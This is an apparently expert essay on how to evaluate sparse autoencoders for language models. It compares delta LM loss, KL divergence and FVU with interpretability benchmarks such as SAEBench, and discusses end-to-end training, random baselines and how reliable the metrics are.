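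In the middle layers, at fixed L0, widening the SAE reduced linear error but left nonlinear error roughly constant. If both trends continue, delta LM loss will approach a floor as SAEs get wider. A stronger encoder, which chose the latents for each activation by search, reduced total FVU by only 3 to 5 per cent and left nonlinear error almost unchanged.

### KL divergence as a rival to loss

Gurnee argued that KL divergence is a better test than loss recovered, because a faithful reconstruction should preserve all of the model's predictions. Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the model chooses between three tokens:

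| Token | Original probability | Spliced probability | Delta LM loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | +1.79 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.79 |

Suppose that replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction changes the probabilities of next tokens A, B and C from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. If A comes next, delta LM loss is zero because A's probability is unchanged, even though the most likely token has changed from B to C. The KL divergence is $0.6\ln 6 - 0.1\ln 6$, or 0.90 nats.

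The objection is weaker for an average over many tokens. If the next token really follows the original model's probabilities, B comes up six times as often as C, and the expected delta LM loss is

$$0.3 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1.79 - 0.1 \times 1.79 = 0.90,$$

the same as the KL divergence. This holds in general. Let $R$ be the distribution that the next token really follows. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim R}[\Delta] = \sum_y R(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \text{KL}(R\,\|\,Q) - \text{KL}(R\,\|\,P).$$

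When $R = P$, the last term is zero and the expected delta LM loss equals $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$. Language models learn to predict text, so on text like their training data, $P$ should be fairly close to $R$ and the two measures should be nearly equal.

The rise in loss and the KL divergence are close for at least one Gemma Scope SAE, which has 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80 and reads the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring SAEs, reports results for it on text from the Pile on the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. Splicing the SAE into the model raised cross-entropy by 0.11 nats, from 2.94 to 3.05, and the KL divergence was 0.10. The SAE explained only 75 per cent of the variance, an FVU of 0.25, so it looks much worse when judged by FVU alone.

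KL divergence is still the less noisy measure. In the three-token example, delta LM loss at a single position has a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats, so an average over 100 such positions would have a standard error of 0.12. KL divergence is 0.90 at each of them. The difference matters most for small samples, such as a single prompt or position.

Lieberum and colleagues generated the chat model's responses at temperature 1, so they sampled each token from the model's unaltered probabilities. In the formula, $R$ therefore equals $P$ on that text, and delta LM loss estimates KL divergence. This means the good result for the base SAEs cannot be an artefact of looking only at the correct token. Switching to KL would not reveal the missing chat features. Finding them would require text where those features affect the model's predictions.

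### How the loss can fall

Delta LM loss is negative when the spliced model predicts the text better than the original does, that is, when $\text{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)$ is smaller than $\text{KL}(R\,\|\,P)$. In the three-token example, if the text follows the probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the expected delta LM loss is −0.90 nats, even though the SAE distorts the model's predictions just as much as before.

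Lieberum and colleagues found that the rise in loss was sometimes negative when they measured it on users' prompts instead of the chat model's responses, meaning that splicing in a base SAE reduced the loss. They attribute this to post-training, which teaches a model to write good responses but gives it no incentive to predict what users will type. $P$ can therefore be far from $R$ on prompts. A base SAE might pull the activations back towards those of the base model, which learned to predict text of all kinds.

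Wang and colleagues found negative changes in loss in a second diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, as well as in Dream-7B. The masked tokens came from real text, so $P$ did not necessarily match $R$. As they allowed more active latents in LLaDA-8B, the change in loss generally moved back towards zero. This would be expected if the SAE's errors caused the improvement, since a better reconstruction should restore the original model's predictions, including the bad ones.

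The cause of the improvement is unclear, but it may be that a crude reconstruction makes an overconfident model less certain. If a model assigns 90 per cent probability to a token that is correct 70 per cent of the time, an SAE that lowers that probability to 70 per cent will reduce the loss. With only two possible tokens, delta LM loss would be −0.15 nats and KL divergence would be 0.12 nats.

Increases and decreases in loss can also cancel in the average. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.2 nats on half the text and lowers it by 0.2 nats on the other half has a delta LM loss of zero. KL divergence is never negative, so its values at different positions cannot cancel.

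Another commenter on Gurnee's post doubted that an SAE ought to preserve the whole distribution, because some differences between the two distributions may be random noise that nobody needs to explain. A fall in the probability of the correct token probably reflects something the model had inferred, whereas a shift among incorrect tokens may reflect nothing of interest. The commenter was torn, though, and agreed that researchers might want to explain cases in which the model is confidently wrong and the SAE changes how it is wrong.

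Gurnee replied that KL divergence already discounts most of the noise because it weights each token by its original probability. If a token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, that token adds only about 0.002 nats to the divergence. To account for the remaining noise, Gurnee proposed using random perturbations to establish a noise floor. Lee and Heimersheim found that this floor rises sharply when the random errors resemble real activations, which makes it hard to establish.

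The case of confident mistakes seems to me the stronger consideration.

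## Checking whether a lower loss means more interpretable features

Delta LM loss, FVU and KL divergence depend only on the SAE's reconstruction, so none of them measures whether a person can make sense of the latents. Researchers test that separately by having people or language models interpret the latents, or by trying to use the latents on a task. If a lower loss meant more interpretable latents, the designs with the best sparsity-fidelity curves should also do best on these tests.

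### Ratings by people and language models

Rajamanoharan and colleagues made this comparison directly in the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs. They trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of three layers. At equal L0, the JumpReLU SAEs had a consistently lower delta LM loss than the Gated ones and matched or slightly beat the TopK ones.

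A human study covered 81 SAEs, one for each combination of design, site, layer and approximate L0 (20, 75 or 150). Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE without knowing the SAE's design. They read passages that activated the latent to different degrees and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it mostly represented one concept. The distribution of the 405 answers was similar for all three designs.

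With 135 answers per design, the study could have detected only a large difference. If the answer was "yes" for 60 per cent of one design's latents, another design's share would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

The automated study was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, read passages marked with a latent's activation values and wrote an explanation of the latent. It then used the explanation to predict the value on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. The mean score was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. An SAE with random weights scored markedly worse. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, so the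 scores don't show that the explanations hold for new text.

Both studies sampled latents at random, which may have hidden a drawback of the lower loss. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06 per cent of the dictionary, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. But 0.06 per cent of 131,000 is about 79 latents, and about eight or more of those would be active on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that Gated SAEs were already close to the best trade-off between loss and sparsity possible without such latents. If so, JumpReLU's advantage in loss depends partly on latents that tend to be harder to interpret.

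### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put together a broader set of tests. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Eight metrics scored the results:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the spliced model keeps its original loss, relative to zero ablation |
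| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can use a description of a latent to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a simple classifier detects a concept from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent stays off because a more specific one has taken over its role |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact (the country Paris is in) without changing a related one (the language spoken there) |
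| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using an irrelevant cue, such as gender when predicting profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's classifier and no other |

Absorption can improve an SAE's curve of delta LM loss against L0 while making its latents less interpretable. Suppose that on the token "short" the model represents both the word itself and the fact that it starts with S. An SAE with a latent for each needs two active latents. It can use only one if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaves the "starts with S" latent off. The reconstruction and the delta LM loss stay the same while L0 falls, so the SAE looks better on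 the plot. But the "starts with S" latent now fails to activate on "short", which nobody would expect from its other activations.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to learn general and specific concepts together. They consist of several nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest has few latents, which favours general concepts. On loss recovered at an L0 below 100, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven designs, behind Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK (a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens). Yet in the L0 range from 40 to 200, they did best on most of the other tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

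The sparsity-fidelity curve still identified the worst design. ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered, and every other design also beat them on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. "Necessary" is best read as a minimum standard, because the slightly worse loss of Matryoshka SAEs did no visible harm.

Whether loss and interpretability improve together also depends on which setting the researcher changes. Widening the dictionary generally improved both loss recovered and automated interpretability, although absorption and SCR got worse for most designs. Raising L0 improved reconstruction, but a lower L0 was often better for human interpretability, so among SAEs that differ only in L0, those with the lowest loss may be harder to understand.

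The Matryoshka results come mainly from Gemma 2 2B. The design's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts only weakly.

### Training SAEs to reduce the loss

Because SAE designs differ in many ways besides their loss, a sharper test is to train SAEs directly on the model's output and see whether the latents improve. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 Small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their purest version had no reconstruction term in its training objective and minimised the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' predictions, plus an L1 penalty. At the same L0, its delta LM loss was less than 45 per cent of a standard SAE's.

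However, the spliced model seemed to compute its predictions differently from the original model. Its activations in later layers were much further from the original model's than they were with a standard SAE. Two of these end-to-end SAEs, trained from different random seeds, also learned quite different latents, whereas two standard SAEs learned similar ones. Many dictionaries can evidently achieve the same low loss, so the loss is no reason to prefer one of them as a description of the model's features.

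Braun and colleagues then added a penalty for reconstruction error in the later layers. This kept most of the improvement in loss and made the latents consistent between seeds. They scored automated explanations of about 200 latents per SAE and found no difference from standard SAEs at similar L0. At similar loss, the end-to-end latents scored higher in two of the three layers tested. But the end-to-end SAEs were much sparser in that comparison, with an L0 of 37 in layer 6 compared with 69 for the standard SAE, and sparsity alone could account for the better scores.

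One objection to optimising for downstream loss is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues replied that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it should optimise for that directly. Their argument is a good reason to want a low loss for its own sake, but it doesn't make a low loss evidence of good latents, since the unstable dictionaries had a low loss too.

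Chen and colleagues separate the loss from the dictionary more cleanly by using low-rank adapters to fit the language model to a frozen SAE. They ran SAEBench on a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with and without adapters throughout the model. With the adapters, the automated interpretability score barely changed, from 0.832 to 0.830, and absorption got very slightly worse. One-latent probe accuracy rose from 0.732 to 0.760, and SCR and TPP also rose. Some adapters sit before the SAE and change its inputs, so scores could shift even with a fixed dictionary.

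Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a way to reduce the loss with less compute. The SAE trains on reconstruction error as usual, then on an equal mix of reconstruction error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This is the objective Gemma Scope 2 later used, with $\beta = 1$. The finetune removed 20 to 50 per cent of the rise in loss, and at most sparsity levels it matched or beat an SAE trained on the mixed objective throughout.

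Karvonen also tried adapters in the language model and small add-on layers after the SAE. Each reduced the loss when used alone but added little when combined with the finetune, so all three seem to correct the same error. That error must be simple, because a very small rank-2 change to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the finetune's benefit. Two SAEs could therefore differ noticeably in delta LM loss and still have learned much the same latents.

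A shorter finetune of 15 million tokens had mixed effects on SAEBench scores. ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR. TopK SAEs changed less. They improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL and unlearning.

SAEs trained on the mixed objective from the start had a similar loss to the finetuned ones but did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Karvonen suspected that the order of the training data was the cause. Training on KL divergence requires whole passages, so each batch contains related tokens, whereas standard training usually shuffles activations from many texts. But the standard SAEs in this comparison were trained on the same text in the same order, so order could explain the gap only if it harmed training on KL divergence more than it harmed standard training.

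One of Karvonen's two defences of the low loss is that SAEBench favours neatly separated concepts, while the model's own representations may be more entangled. End-to-end SAEs could then be more faithful to the model and still score worse on SAEBench, though none of these experiments tests this.

The better defence of a lower loss is that it may help circuit analysis, which traces how latents combine to produce a behaviour. Researchers have to include the SAE's reconstruction error as an unexplained component, and it is often among the largest contributors to the result. A more faithful reconstruction should reduce that contribution. Karvonen did not test this on circuits, but the argument is plausible and doesn't require the latents to become easier to interpret.

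### How reliable are the other metrics?

The case against relying on the loss depends on the reliability of the metrics that conflict with it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench metrics by repeating each one on the same SAE with different random seeds and tracking scores over the course of training. Where possible, it also compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic activations built from known features.

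TPP and SCR did badly. Both remove the latents most associated with a concept. When they removed 500 latents, scores fell as training progressed, as if training made SAEs worse. On the synthetic data, with the standard setting of 10 latents, TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10, SCR scored an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either metric.

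The remaining metrics were usable but noisier than those based on reconstruction. Chanin took four deliberately different SAEs and divided the spread between their scores by the fluctuation between training checkpoints:

| Metric | Spread divided by fluctuation |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.4 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, standard version, one latent | 4.2 |
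| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

These ratios help to explain why researchers keep using reconstruction measures, but a steady measure can still track the wrong thing.

Without TPP and SCR, the Matryoshka result still holds, but only absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing support it. Chanin did not audit absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault. Fully end-to-end SAEs still do poorly on RAVEL and absorption. Karvonen's finetuning still has mixed effects, because RAVEL scores improved for ReLU SAEs and declined for TopK ones.

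The adapters reduced the loss without clearly improving the latents, as one would expect with a frozen dictionary. Apart from SCR and TPP, the only gain was 0.028 in one-latent probing. That is below the difference of about 0.035 that Chanin estimates is needed to reliably distinguish two single runs of that test.

Chanin also checked whether the metrics agreed with one another. Their rankings of the four very different SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44, but for four variants of the Matryoshka design the average was only 0.08. These figures are rough because each comparison involves just four kinds of SAE. They suggest that a large improvement may show up on several metrics at once, while a small improvement on one metric predicts little about the others.

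Delta LM loss can catch at least one fault that the interpretability scores miss. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired on the same inputs but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing hardly changed and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, because both depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL, which puts the edited reconstruction back into the model, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Splicing this SAE into the model should also raise the loss sharply, since the later layers would receive scrambled activations.

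### Random baselines

Another weakness of automated interpretability is that it can score latents from random networks about as high as latents from trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model explained 100 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether a passage had the right tokens highlighted. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially with larger models. A control that gave each token a new random embedding at every appearance scored close to chance.

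Random networks still carry information about the current token, so an SAE can find latents that fire on a single word. Such latents are easy to explain, although they reflect nothing that the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, latents covered a wider range of tokens in deeper layers. A latent can therefore get a high explanation score without capturing any learned computation.

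Loss recovered can't be used to settle the matter, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE. In a March 2025 update to the web version of *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia-1B and got a more encouraging result. SAEs for the trained model scored significantly higher than SAEs for the random one on most of their metrics, with the exception of TPP. They caution that most of the metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

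Another approach keeps the trained language model and randomises parts of the SAE. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin's own random SAE, adjusted to the same L0 as a Gemma Scope SAE, did worse than that SAE on all six audited metrics, including automated interpretability (0.694 against 0.790). The results may conflict because the studies built their baselines differently. Even in Chanin's test, the random SAE achieved most of the trained SAE's automated interpretability score, so a score of 0.7 means little without a baseline for comparison.

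### Results on practical tasks

Tests of practical use compare SAEs with simpler methods as well as with one another. Chanin summarises several in which SAEs did poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting a model and adding the average difference between two sets of activations both steered its behaviour better than SAEs did.

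Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, reported similar results in 2025 on a safety-relevant probing task. The team said in the report's title that it was "deprioritising SAE research", but Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

These results limit what any proxy can establish, including delta LM loss and interpretability scores. A proxy may correctly identify the best of a hundred SAEs even if all hundred are worse than logistic regression at the task. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's own tasks. But logistic regression needs labelled examples of the concept to be detected, so its success doesn't show whether SAEs are useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.
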